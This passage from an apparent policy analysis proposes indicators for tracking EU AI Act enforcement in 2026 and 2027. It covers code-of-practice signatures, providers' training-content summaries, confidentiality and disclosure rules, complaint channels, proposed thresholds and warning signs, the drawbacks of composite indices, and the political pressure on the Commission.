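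Seven of the 11 developers signed the Safety and Security chapter, a coverage share of 64%. Leaving out the three Chinese companies raises the share to 88% (seven of eight), and adding ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi lowers it to 50% (seven of 14). Anyone tracking this share should therefore publish the list of developers and keep it fixed between counts, or report the old and new lists side by side.

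| Measure | How to calculate it | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | Chapters signed ÷ (3 × developers on the list) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Withdrawals | Developers on the list that left the code | None known |
| Partial withdrawals | Developers on the list that dropped a chapter | None known |
| Taskforce participation | Taskforce members ÷ signatories | "Most", according to the Commission |

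xAI does not count as a partial withdrawal because it never signed the other two chapters.

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that the Commission says most signatories have joined. The taskforce's rules of procedure include a membership list, so anyone can calculate the exact share. Membership shows that a company is still engaged with the code, but it also gives the company a place to argue for lenient interpretations of it. If a major developer left the taskforce but remained a signatory, its departure would be worth recording as a possible first step towards withdrawal from the code.

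### The transparency code for AI-generated content

A different code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The figure of "more than 180 stakeholders" in CADE's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* counts contributors to the drafting, not signatories.

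Signing the transparency code has much the same effect as signing the GPAI code. In the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the AI Office promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code.

The number of signatures is much higher partly because many more organisations can sign. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that the code has separate sections for providers and deployers, which they can sign independently, and that even organisations not bound by Article 50 can sign. For example, a company that builds an image generator and a newspaper that labels its AI-generated pictures can each sign.

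The share of deployers that have signed the code cannot be calculated, because nobody has a list of every business that publishes deepfakes or AI-written news. For providers, an observer could take a fixed list of widely used image, video and text generators and record which of their developers signed the provider section.

### Training summaries as a test of compliance

Providers of general-purpose AI models can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but they must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission can enforce the rules only from 2027 for models that were already on the market when this duty began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

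Outsiders can check whether providers have published the required summary of training content. The European Commission requires the summary to be public by the day the model reaches the EU market, both in a clearly visible place on the provider's website and wherever the provider distributes the model. The official template includes a field for that date, so an observer can calculate how late a summary was. There is no central register, so observers have to check each provider separately.

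A research group has done much of this work. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries on 2 December 2026, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the researchers found none. The two simplest shares give quite different results:

*share by model = summaries found ÷ (summaries found + models without one) = 80 ÷ 126 = 63%*

*share by provider = providers with at least one summary ÷ all providers in the audit = 28 ÷ 32 = 88%*

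The four providers with no summaries were Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER, all of which signed the full code. Google had the most models without a summary, 14, but it publishes summaries for whole model families, and these may cover some of the 14.

Both shares are probably too high, because the audit is incomplete. All 46 models without a summary belong to signatories, probably because of which providers the researchers checked. In August the lab criticised the lack of summaries from Chinese developers, yet its December list leaves out Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi. Adding those five would lower the share by provider to 76%. The first RFIs over missing summaries went to more than 30 companies, so many more summaries may be missing.

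The timing of training-content summaries suggests that enforcement matters more than signing the code of practice. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without summaries. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that only four providers had published any by 24 March 2026, all for small or open-source models. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission could impose fines. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August, and the number doubled over the next four months.

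In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent also had summaries. The RFIs may have prompted this, but the list of recipients is secret, and the researchers may have overlooked earlier summaries.

### How good the summaries are

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and use it). The grades combine 242 checks, each weighted from 1 to 25 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Methodology*).

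Only ten of the 64 summaries graded by December scored B+ or better on both criteria, and all ten came from smaller or non-profit developers, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ on either criterion. Meta, which refused to sign the code, had almost the same grades as Anthropic, which signed it, so signing made no visible difference to the summaries.

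The AI Accountability Lab repeatedly found the same faults. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. In August no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. A newspaper could not tell from such a summary whether a company had trained a model on its articles.

A low grade is not a legal finding, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and interpret the Act strictly. The AI Office could accept a summary that they would fail. Open Future argues that the template itself is too weak because it accepts broad ranges for the amount of data. The grades are still useful for comparing providers and for seeing whether the summaries improve after the AI Office intervenes.

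### Why signatures and withdrawals are ambiguous

Companies may sign because they fear enforcement, because the code asks little of them or because it looks good to customers. A simple formula brings these reasons together. Let *C* be the extra cost of following the code, *S* the expected cost of staying outside it (the gap analysis, the additional requests and the higher risk of a fine) and *R* the value of a better reputation. Signing pays when

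*C < S + R*

A hypothetical company for which *C* is €5 million, *S* is €8 million and *R* is €1 million signs the code, because *C* is less than *S* + *R* (€9 million). If the AI Office stops questioning non-signatories and *S* falls to €1 million, the company leaves, because *C* is now more than *S* + *R* (€2 million). It would also leave if a stricter revision raised *C* to €10 million while enforcement stayed as strong as before, and the two departures would look the same from the outside. A very lenient code, with a *C* of €0.5 million, would keep every signature even if *S* were zero.

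The Commission's response to a withdrawal helps to tell the two departures apart because it shows how large *S* is. Suppose that within 90 days of a withdrawal, a strict regulator would request the company's gap analysis in 85% of cases and a weak one in 30% (these figures are also invented). If no request came, the ratio would be 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7, and an observer who began at even odds would put the chance of weak enforcement at 82%. If a request came, that chance would fall to 26%.

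The Commission's treatment of Meta is a similar test because Meta never signed the code. The Commission said non-signatories might face extra scrutiny, but there is no public evidence of this yet, and the public record does not show whether Meta has received more requests for information than its competitors. The cash.ch article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names two recipients of such requests, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are signatories, so signing does not protect a company from requests after a serious incident.

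### Revisions of the code

The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should be finished by about July 2027. Signatories will be free not to sign the updated text, so a company could leave without announcing a withdrawal. Observers should count a signatory as withdrawn if it has not signed the updated text within six months of its publication.

The AI Office can also change what the code requires without amending it, by publishing interpretations of it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives providers a detailed checklist, which makes it harder to claim compliance by pointing to a vague organisation chart. A later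 document could just as easily interpret a commitment so loosely that it has no effect.

Removing a commitment from the code would not always weaken the rules, because a binding standard might replace it. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as an interim measure until standards arrive in August 2027 or later. But no such standards had been requested by October 2026, so a commitment dropped in 2027 would probably have nothing to replace it.

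### Warning signs

It is a warning sign if a developer on the working list leaves the code, or drops the Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission sends no request for information within 90 days. These requests are mostly confidential, but the Commission has confirmed sending them before, so journalists and members of the European Parliament can ask whether it sent one. If it refuses to answer, the entry should read "unknown".

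A revised code that drops or loosens a safety commitment is a warning sign if no other rule covers the same risk. The warning is stronger if a major signatory had threatened to leave over that commitment, because the Commission would then be keeping its coverage share high by lowering *C*. Interpreting the coverage share after a revision therefore requires comparing the old and new texts.

The date to check training summaries is 2 August 2027, a year after enforcement began. If any of the four signatories without a summary still has none, and the Commission has neither opened proceedings nor explained why the duty does not apply, enforcement is failing on one of the easiest breaches to prove. Older models should have their own column from that day, because adding them to the total could lower the share with summaries even if no provider's behaviour gets worse.

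The quality of the summaries needs a separate test on the same date. If around 16% of summaries still score at least B+ on both criteria, and the AI Office has not made any provider correct a summary, companies will have learned that publishing the form is enough.

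## Data sources, and what stays confidential

Anyone can check whether a company has published a training summary. Most other evidence of enforcement comes from the authorities, which decide much of what the public learns. The AI Act requires them to report a lot of information, but mostly to one another.

### Which sources to trust for what

The table ranks the main sources from most to least reliable.

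| Source | New information | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Journal | Most working days | The wording of the Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 | Whether anyone applies it |
| National gazettes and registers | Varies by country | The day Italy completed its authority's powers | Anything about the other 26 states |
| EU budget documents | Yearly | How many staff the Commission has | How many of them enforce the AI Act |
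| Answers to parliamentary questions | Irregularly | That the AI safety unit had over 40 staff in June 2026 | Whether that includes trainees |
| Commission press releases and policy pages | Weekly or more often | That the Commission counts nine banned practices | Why eight names left the list of code signatories |
| Summaries of AI Board and Advisory Forum meetings | Every few months | That governments discussed the banned practices on 18 November 2026 | Which cases they discussed |
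| Independent trackers and newsletters | Every two weeks to twice a year | That researchers found no training summary for 46 models | That no summary exists |
| Press reports from unnamed officials | Irregularly | That proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic are worth watching for | That the Commission has opened them |

Sources near the top either have legal force or have a named official who answers for them to Parliament, while those near the bottom are mostly secondhand.

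The order changes when assessing the Commission's own enforcement. The Commission has an interest in describing its enforcement as effective, so an independent audit with a published method is better evidence than its press releases.

Several articles can also share one origin, in which case they count as a single source. For example, Uuk's list of the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic summarises a news report that relies on a Commission spokesperson.

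### Reports that the Act requires

The table lists the reports most relevant to enforcement, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who reports, and on what | Due | Explicit duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70(6) | Member states, on their authorities' money and staff | 2 August 2025, then every two years | No |
| 74(2) | Market surveillance authorities, on banned practices and the measures they took | Every year | No |
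| 99(11) | Member states, on their fines and related court cases | Every year | No |
| 100(7) | European Data Protection Supervisor, on its fines against EU bodies | Every year | No |
| 112(1) | Commission, on whether to change the list of bans or Annex III | Every year | No |
| 67(10) | Advisory Forum, on its own activities | Every year | Yes |
| 112(2) | Commission, on Annex III, the transparency duties and the system of supervision | 2 August 2028, then every four years | No |
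| 112(5) | Commission, on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | 2 August 2028 | No |
| 112(3) | Commission, on the whole Act | 2 August 2029, then every four years | Yes |
| 112(13) | Commission, on enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No |

In early December 2026, none of these reports was known to be public, and the last four were not yet due. The Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia, adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November, so its first report will probably come in 2027.

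The gap matters most for the national reports on authorities' resources. The Commission usually publishes what it sends to Parliament and the Council, even without an explicit duty. But under the text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, it passes the national reports to the AI Board "for discussion and possible recommendations", and nobody has to publish them. The first reports were due on the same day that governments had to appoint the authorities, and a government that had not chosen an authority would have struggled to describe that authority's budget.

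The Commission should also have completed two annual reviews of the banned practices by now, counting from August 2024. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushed the new bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material through the wrong process, because the annual review already existed for considering such changes. A published review would at least have recorded which other practices the Commission considered banning and why it left them out.

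The 2028 report on supervision could be the first official account of national enforcement across the EU, but the Commission has no explicit duty to publish it. The first report covering enforcement that it must publish is its 2029 report on the whole Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the 2028 report must pay particular attention to authorities' resources, the fines that member states have imposed and the standards adopted so far. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties without moving this report's due date. On that date, the Annex III duties will have applied for 244 days instead of two years, and the Annex I duties will only just be starting to apply. A low count of fines for high-risk systems in the 2028 report will therefore be little evidence of how strongly the Act is enforced. The 2029 report should be more informative, and it must also consider whether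 the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act.

### How complaints and incidents reach the regulators

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office runs for people who suspect a breach. Providers' reports of serious incidents are a fourth source.

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous | Ratio to track |
|---|---|---|---|
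| Complaints tool | Anyone, about an AI system that the AI Office supervises | No | Complaints acted on ÷ complaints assessed |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Yes | Reports acted on ÷ reports assessed |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build on another company's model | No | Complaints acted on ÷ complaints assessed |
| Serious-incident reports | Providers, who have to report | No | Reports acted on within seven days ÷ reports received |

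The Commission was not known to have published counts for any of them by early December 2026. If it does, the first three channels need a second ratio as well, because complaints can pile up before anyone reads them:

*assessed share = complaints assessed ÷ complaints received*

In an invented example, the AI Office receives 400 complaints in one year, assesses 300 and acts on 30. The next year it receives 1,000, assesses 500 and acts on 50. The number it acts on rises by two-thirds and remains 10% of those assessed, but the share of complaints it assesses falls from 75% to 50%. This suggests that the office has too few staff, rather than that it is reluctant to act.

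"Acted on" should mean a dated formal step, such as an information request or the opening of an investigation. If the AI Office forwards a complaint to a national authority, the record should show it as open until that authority decides. Complaints about other laws, such as data protection, need their own column because the office has to reject them.

Whistleblower reports will probably be few. If the Commission published a count for each company, a company with only one report might work out who had sent it. A yearly total for all companies avoids this and is enough to calculate the ratio.

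Under Article 73, a provider of a high-risk system normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority that receives the report then has seven days to take appropriate measures. These duties start with the high-risk rules in December 2027, although providers of systemic-risk models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A rising number of reports could mean either more harm or more honest providers, so the share of reports that received a timely response is the better measure.

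The channels also do not cover every complaint. A newspaper that cannot find a model's training summary cannot use the complaints tool, which excludes model providers' duties. It can use the downstream channel only if it has built an AI system on the model, and the whistleblower tool is for insiders. The newspaper can still write to the AI Office, but its letter would not appear in any of the counts.

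### What the confidentiality rules hide

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential information. This includes trade secrets, source code, and information whose disclosure could harm inspections, investigations, public or national security, or criminal or administrative proceedings.

These grounds cover most of what companies write in reply to an RFI. A detailed reply about how a laboratory isolates its test environments would probably contain trade secrets and could help an attacker.

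The Commission has less reason to hide who received an RFI. A company's name is not a trade secret, so the Commission would have to argue that naming the company could harm the inquiry. Naming a company may harm a surprise investigation, but not an inquiry sent by letter to more than 30 companies about a document that should already be public. The Commission has also confirmed its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and described their subject, so it does not always treat such facts as secret. Companies can disclose their own RFIs too, because Article 78 protects information that authorities obtain but does not require the company that supplied it to keep it secret.

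Totals are the hardest data to justify keeping confidential. If the AI Office reported that it had sent 45 requests for information to 38 companies in a year (both figures are invented), it would reveal nothing about any individual company.

Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need them. Some evidence may therefore be deleted before the reason for secrecy has passed, so observers should ask for totals while cases are recent.

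The AI Office must publish its final decisions on the AI systems it supervises, but when the Commission fines a GPAI provider, Article 101 requires it only to inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The Commission would almost certainly announce a large fine, but if it closed a case without a fine, the public might not find out.

Some outsiders, such as the members of the Advisory Forum, hear more about enforcement than the public does. Uuk reports that the AI Office updated the Forum on its enforcement activities on 16 November, though his summary includes no cases or numbers. The Forum's two new co-chairs, from CDT's European branch and the Portuguese company Starkdata, could ask the office for yearly totals to include in the Forum's annual report.

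### How to obtain more

The fastest way to get a figure is often a question from a member of the European Parliament. The AI Office's staff figures from June 2026 exist because Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Members can ask for a total that no existing document contains. But the Commission chooses how precisely to answer, and in this case it said only that the staff numbered "over 40".

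Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents held by EU institutions. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15. It may refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must still release any parts of the document that would not cause such harm. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider. If it refuses again, the applicant can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates free of charge but cannot force EU institutions to act.

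One such request concerned the AI Act. The Commission refused to release parts of four documents about its proposal for the Act, and the applicant complained to the Ombudsman on 13 February 2024. According to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024), the case closed on 5 November as "settled by the institution", meaning that the Commission resolved the complaint itself. The complaint succeeded after 266 days, when the Act had already been in force for three months. Files from an open investigation would be harder to get, because the exceptions for investigations and business secrets would both apply.

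The Commission refused a similar request under the Digital Services Act, for a risk assessment report by the platform X. It argued that disclosure could undermine its investigation and harm the company. In May 2026 the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had relied on general arguments instead of assessing the report individually, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* says the Commission did not follow her recommendation to assess the report for release. The Commission will probably make the same argument when someone requests a model provider's safety documents.

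The Ombudsman can also press the Commission to explain itself. In February 2026 she opened an inquiry into the GPAI code after a member of Parliament complained that the code exempted providers from some of the record-keeping on energy use that the Act requires (case 3162/2025/MIK; Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked the Commission to clarify its position that it has no power to assess individual elements of the code. In a separate inquiry into AI standards, she asked how the Commission would handle requests for documents about the drafting process (Anjinho, 2026). The Commission's answer would show whether such a request is worth making before anyone files one.

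These routes are too slow for news, but they suit indicators that change once a year. The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays* reports that disputes over access to documents rose from about 30% of the Ombudsman's cases to more than 40% in 2024, largely because institutions answered late. A request is most likely to succeed if it is narrow, such as one for the dates and legal bases of all RFIs without the companies' names.

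### Keeping the figures comparable

The Commission changes its policy pages without displaying the old versions. In August 2026, the list of code signatories did not show that eight names had been removed. An observer should save a copy of each page on the same day every month, for example through a public web archive.

The Commission's online copy of the Act now follows the version of 27 July 2026, with the amended passages labelled, so a copy saved in April can show a deadline that no longer applies. The log should record which version of the Act it is based on.

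Each figure needs two dates, the day it describes and the day the observer read it. It also needs a definition in the same row, such as one specifying whether a count of code signatories includes xAI.

When sources conflict, the log should keep each figure with its source. Averaging them creates a new error, such as a date for the first RFIs that no source has reported. For staff numbers, the change over time within one source is more reliable than the difference between two sources. If a figure turns out to be wrong, it should stay in the log with a note explaining the error, or somebody will find it again later and add it as new.

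### Warning signs

Disclosure counts as shrinking when the public learns less than it did before. Silence about an open case does not count, because Article 78 can justify it.

The simplest sign is a missed report. Member states' second reports on their authorities' resources are due on 2 August 2027. These need not be public, so a report counts as missed if the Commission is asked and does not confirm by 2 November 2027 that it has received all 27. Either of the two Commission reports due on 2 August 2028 counts as missed if it is still outstanding three months later.

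The second sign is that authorities withhold a figure on two consecutive occasions after giving it at least twice, and offer no comparable replacement. The test requires two refusals because one might be an oversight. It can already be applied to the safety unit's headcount, which Virkkunen gave in June 2026 and a Commission official gave in July. A new definition also counts if it breaks the series and the Commission will not supply both the old and new figures for at least one date.

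Lawmakers can also reduce disclosure. Providers that judge their Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it in a public EU database, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to include a summary of their reasons and a list of the countries where the system is on sale. This will make it harder for outsiders to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself. The same law requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on AI systems, so the record should include both the loss and the gain in disclosure.

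If the Commission has published no complaint figures by 2 August 2027, after a full year of enforcement, disclosure is poor but has not declined, because there were no earlier figures. The lack of figures becomes a warning sign if a member of Parliament asks for the yearly totals and the Commission refuses to give them.

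## Reading the indicators together: baselines, thresholds and warning signs

The table lists the main indicators, with their values in early December 2026 and three possible readings at the next test. The thresholds are proposals, and the Commission has adopted none of them.

| Indicator | Early December 2026 | Since August | Review | Stronger | Unclear | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk start dates | Postponed by 487 days (Annex III) and 366 (Annex I) | Unchanged | Every six months | Both new dates hold, with no wider exemption | Proposal to move a date, made more than six months before it | Second postponement, "stop the clock" proposal or wider exemption |
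| High-risk classification guidelines | Draft; no final text confirmed | Unchanged | Quarterly | Final by 2 June 2027, as strict as the draft | Final by then, with minor passages loosened | Not final by then, or no rule against splitting systems |
| Harmonised standards | 1 of 10 areas | Up from 0 | Quarterly | At least 5 areas by 2 June 2027, including risk management | Short of that, but the Commission has proposed common specifications | Short of that, with no such proposal |
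| Safety unit staff | 38 (July) | No new count | Every six months | At least 50 on 30 July 2027 | 39 to 49 | 38 or fewer, unless most recruits joined the compliance unit |
| National authorities | 11 of 27 appointments final (9 November) | Probably up (5 in April) | Quarterly | All 27 states have an authority that can fine by 2 June 2027 | Anything in between | A state has neither an authority nor a reasoned opinion |
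| Infringement cases against late states | None known against 16 states | Unchanged | Quarterly | Letters to all late states by 31 January 2027 | Letters to some | Letters to none |
| OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries | RFIs answered; no higher step | Up from informal talks | Monthly | Evaluation or proceedings by 24 May 2027 | Closed by then | Neither |
| Outcomes of other RFIs | Unknown | More than 30 recipients, up from 0 | Quarterly | Most replies older than six months have an outcome | Too few replies that old | Most have no outcome |
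| Article 92 evaluations | 0 | Unchanged | Quarterly | At least 1 by 2 August 2027 | None, but tests with equally deep voluntary access | None, and only documents checked |
| Fines, orders and binding commitments | 0 | Unchanged | Yearly | A fine above the company's gain, or an order that outsiders confirm it obeyed | None yet, before 2 August 2029 | None by then, or an order ignored without penalty |
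| Safety chapter of the GPAI code | 7 of 11 developers | Unchanged in September | Quarterly | More developers sign an equally strict text | No change, or a withdrawal followed by an RFI within 90 days | Withdrawal with no RFI, or a safety commitment dropped and not replaced |
| Training summaries | 28 of 32 audited providers | Up | Quarterly | All 32 by 2 August 2027, with better grades | Gaps that the Commission has acted on or explained | Unexplained gaps, or poor grades and no corrections |
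| Disclosure | No complaint totals; staff figures given in June and July | No new totals | Yearly | Yearly totals for complaints and RFIs | No totals, but no refusal | Totals refused to a member of Parliament, or staff figures withheld twice |

Some thresholds are easier to defend than others. The threshold of 50 people in the safety unit is a round number, 12 more than in July, and an observer could reasonably choose 45 or 55. The 2 June 2027 threshold is easier to defend because it falls six months before the Annex III duties start, and the Commission once proposed six months of preparation time.

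"Unclear" means that the available facts fit both strong and weak enforcement. If the Commission withholds a figure, the entry should read "unknown". Otherwise a regulator could make a bad result look ambiguous by keeping it secret.

### Why a single index would mislead

These rows could be combined into one score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for doing this. They include putting the measures on a common scale, weighting them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

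Whether a combined score for AI Act enforcement rises or falls can depend entirely on how its parts are weighted. In an invented example, an observer scores three parts of enforcement from 0 to 1. Over a year, the calendar score falls from 1.0 to 0.6 because lawmakers postpone some duties, the resources score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the actions score rises from 0 to 0.3.

| Weights | Score before | Score after | Change |
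|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0 |
| Half on the calendar, a quarter on each of the others | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.10 |
| Half on actions, a quarter on each of the others | 0.350 | 0.425 | +0.075 |

The same events make enforcement appear unchanged, weaker or stronger, depending on how the indicators are weighted. The handbook covers eight approaches to choosing weights, from statistical analysis to public opinion, and compares how countries rank under different ones. But it deals with indices that compare many countries, and statistical methods need many cases to find a pattern. The AI Office is a single case with only four months of enforcement, so any weights would be a matter of opinion. A campaigner against discrimination would probably give more weight to the calendar, while a researcher worried about the most capable models would give more to actions.

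The index also depends on the scale used for each indicator. A score of 0.3 for actions might mean that the office took three formal steps when the observer expected a strong regulator to take ten. If the observer had expected five, the score would be 0.6, and the equally weighted index would rise by 0.10 instead of staying the same.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them creates a different problem, because a single zero makes the combined score zero. In the example, the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) rises from 0 to 0.45. At the start, an office that is still preparing its first case gets the same score as one with no staff or legal powers.

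Averaging the indicators also treats progress in one area as making up for decline in another. The postponement affects people whom AI systems assess for jobs, loans or school places, while most of the AI Office's formal steps concern model developers. For example, a letter to OpenAI does not help a job applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects in 2027.

An index could still be useful, because few people will read a table with 13 rows. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) accepts that indices simplify reality but argues that they help to focus policy debates. However, a list of the warning signs that have appeared would be nearly as short as an index and much harder to misread. Anyone who still wants an index should publish versions with different sets of weights and claim a trend only if all versions move in the same direction.

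### Combinations of signals

A second warning sign can add little information if it has the same cause as the first. Suppose a lack of model evaluations is twice as likely under weak enforcement as under strong, and long silence after companies reply is three times as likely (both ratios are invented). If the signs were independent under both weak and strong enforcement, the ratios would multiply to 6, and an observer who began at even odds would put the chance of weak enforcement at 86%. But a shortage of testers could cause both signs. If evaluations were almost always lacking when there was silence, seeing both signs would be little more informative than seeing silence alone, which gives 75%.

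The most useful combinations are those in which one indicator improves while a related one does not. Four of them are worth looking for.

**More staff but no escalation.** Suppose the safety unit grows to 55 people by the end of 2027 and the AI Office still has not evaluated a model. Some recruits may still be on probation, or informal talks may be solving problems before formal steps are needed. An observer can test both explanations by checking how many staff have been in post for a year, and what changes companies have made after talks and on what dates. If the unit has had 50 experienced people for a year and the Commission cannot point to any evaluation or correction, a lack of staff no longer explains the inaction.

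**Many RFIs with long silences.** According to Arab48, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October 2026. By mid-April 2027, those replies will be at least six months old. The office may need that long to check technical answers, or may have been satisfied and seen no reason to announce it. The best test is to ask how many of the inquiries have ended and why. Follow-up questions, if their content becomes public, also help show whether anybody has studied the first reply, because somebody who had would be more likely to request a specific missing test report than to repeat the original questions.

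Fines that fall only on small companies may be a sign that authorities favour large ones, but a short run of them can occur by chance. Suppose authorities have 20 open cases, 12 against small companies and eight against large ones. If each case were equally likely to produce the next fine, the first three fines would all fall on small companies 19% of the time, and the first five would 5% of the time. Three such fines would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism. Even five could have an innocent explanation, because large companies' cases are often more complicated and their lawyers contest more. The fairest test compares companies that committed the same simple breach. If a start-up is fined for a missing training summary and a large developer with the same gap is not, complexity is unlikely to explain the difference.

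**On-time guidance that narrows duties.** The Commission could publish its high-risk guidelines early but exempt many systems that the draft covered. It might have a good reason, for example if comments showed that the draft went further than the Act allows. To check, an observer can classify ten real products under the draft now and again under the final text. If the number of high-risk products falls from eight to five, the Commission should be able to identify the words in the Act that exclude the other three. If its only reason for excluding them is the cost to companies, it has weakened the rule.

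### Political pressure

Governments, companies and campaigners try to influence how the Commission enforces the Act. An observer should record their demands but not score them, because a demand does not change enforcement until an authority or lawmaker acts on it.

The pressure for restraint comes partly from the US government. After the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. According to Bloomberg, proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase these tensions.

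So far, little public evidence suggests that the threats have stopped the Commission. It sent RFIs to both companies after Trump's warning. It had also opened a Digital Services Act investigation into X in January over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing EU rules despite American resistance. Her promise is weaker evidence than the RFIs, though sending an RFI is the formal step that takes the least effort.

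European companies have also pressed for delay. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that in July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission declined a general grace period, but 139 days later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The proposal left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

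That sequence does not prove that lobbying caused the delay. In the Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, small technology firms asked for a postponement because the standards would not be ready in time, and they were right about that. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement with EDRi and seven other groups, argues that the Omnibus emboldens lobbyists and makes it normal to reopen protections for fundamental rights. Both claims can be true, since a justified delay can still encourage companies to ask for another.

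Other critics want faster enforcement. In September 2026 Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen* notes that he was one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, and quotes him as saying that the Commission's whole way of working is unsuited to such rapid change. His criticism is significant because it comes from one of von der Leyen's political allies. But he made it less than eight weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, which was too early for any enforcement record to support or refute it.

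Two open letters asked the Commission to use its powers fully. In July 2026, researchers and civil-society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to act "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

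The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed their November letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. According to Uuk, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. The letter is evidence of what supporters of strict enforcement expect, but it does not show that the Commission had been slow. By then, the Commission had sent requests for information about the summer's incidents.

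According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights are also among those that have called for strong enforcement.

The European Commission defends its preference for dialogue in its FAQ, saying that a year of technical talks has already given the AI Office information and helped providers improve how they assess and reduce risks. Talks are quicker than litigation and suit an office with few staff. They are also compatible with strong enforcement if the office takes a formal step when talks fail, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

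Christoph suggests a useful test of the Commission's dialogue with companies: whether the talks end in binding commitments. He argues that if the AI Office accepted vague assurances, companies would see that it wants to avoid confrontation. A public commitment to, say, an independent test before each release would support the Commission's case for dialogue.

The Commission's main argument for simplification is that companies lacked the means to comply. That can justify changing a date or removing duplicate paperwork, but not leaving a duty unenforced once it applies and the guidance is ready.

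### What would show that pressure changed a decision

A delay soon after a threat is weak evidence that the threat caused it. If American officials threatened the EU over its technology laws once a month on average, at random times, 63% of delays would come within a month after a threat even if the threats had no influence.

Better evidence would start with a case that was ready to proceed. Bloomberg's report of planned proceedings is some evidence of this, but its sources are anonymous. A draft decision or a dated internal timetable would be stronger. The observer then needs to know whether the Commission departed from the plan, whether it had a procedural or legal reason for doing so, and whether it treated similar cases the same way.

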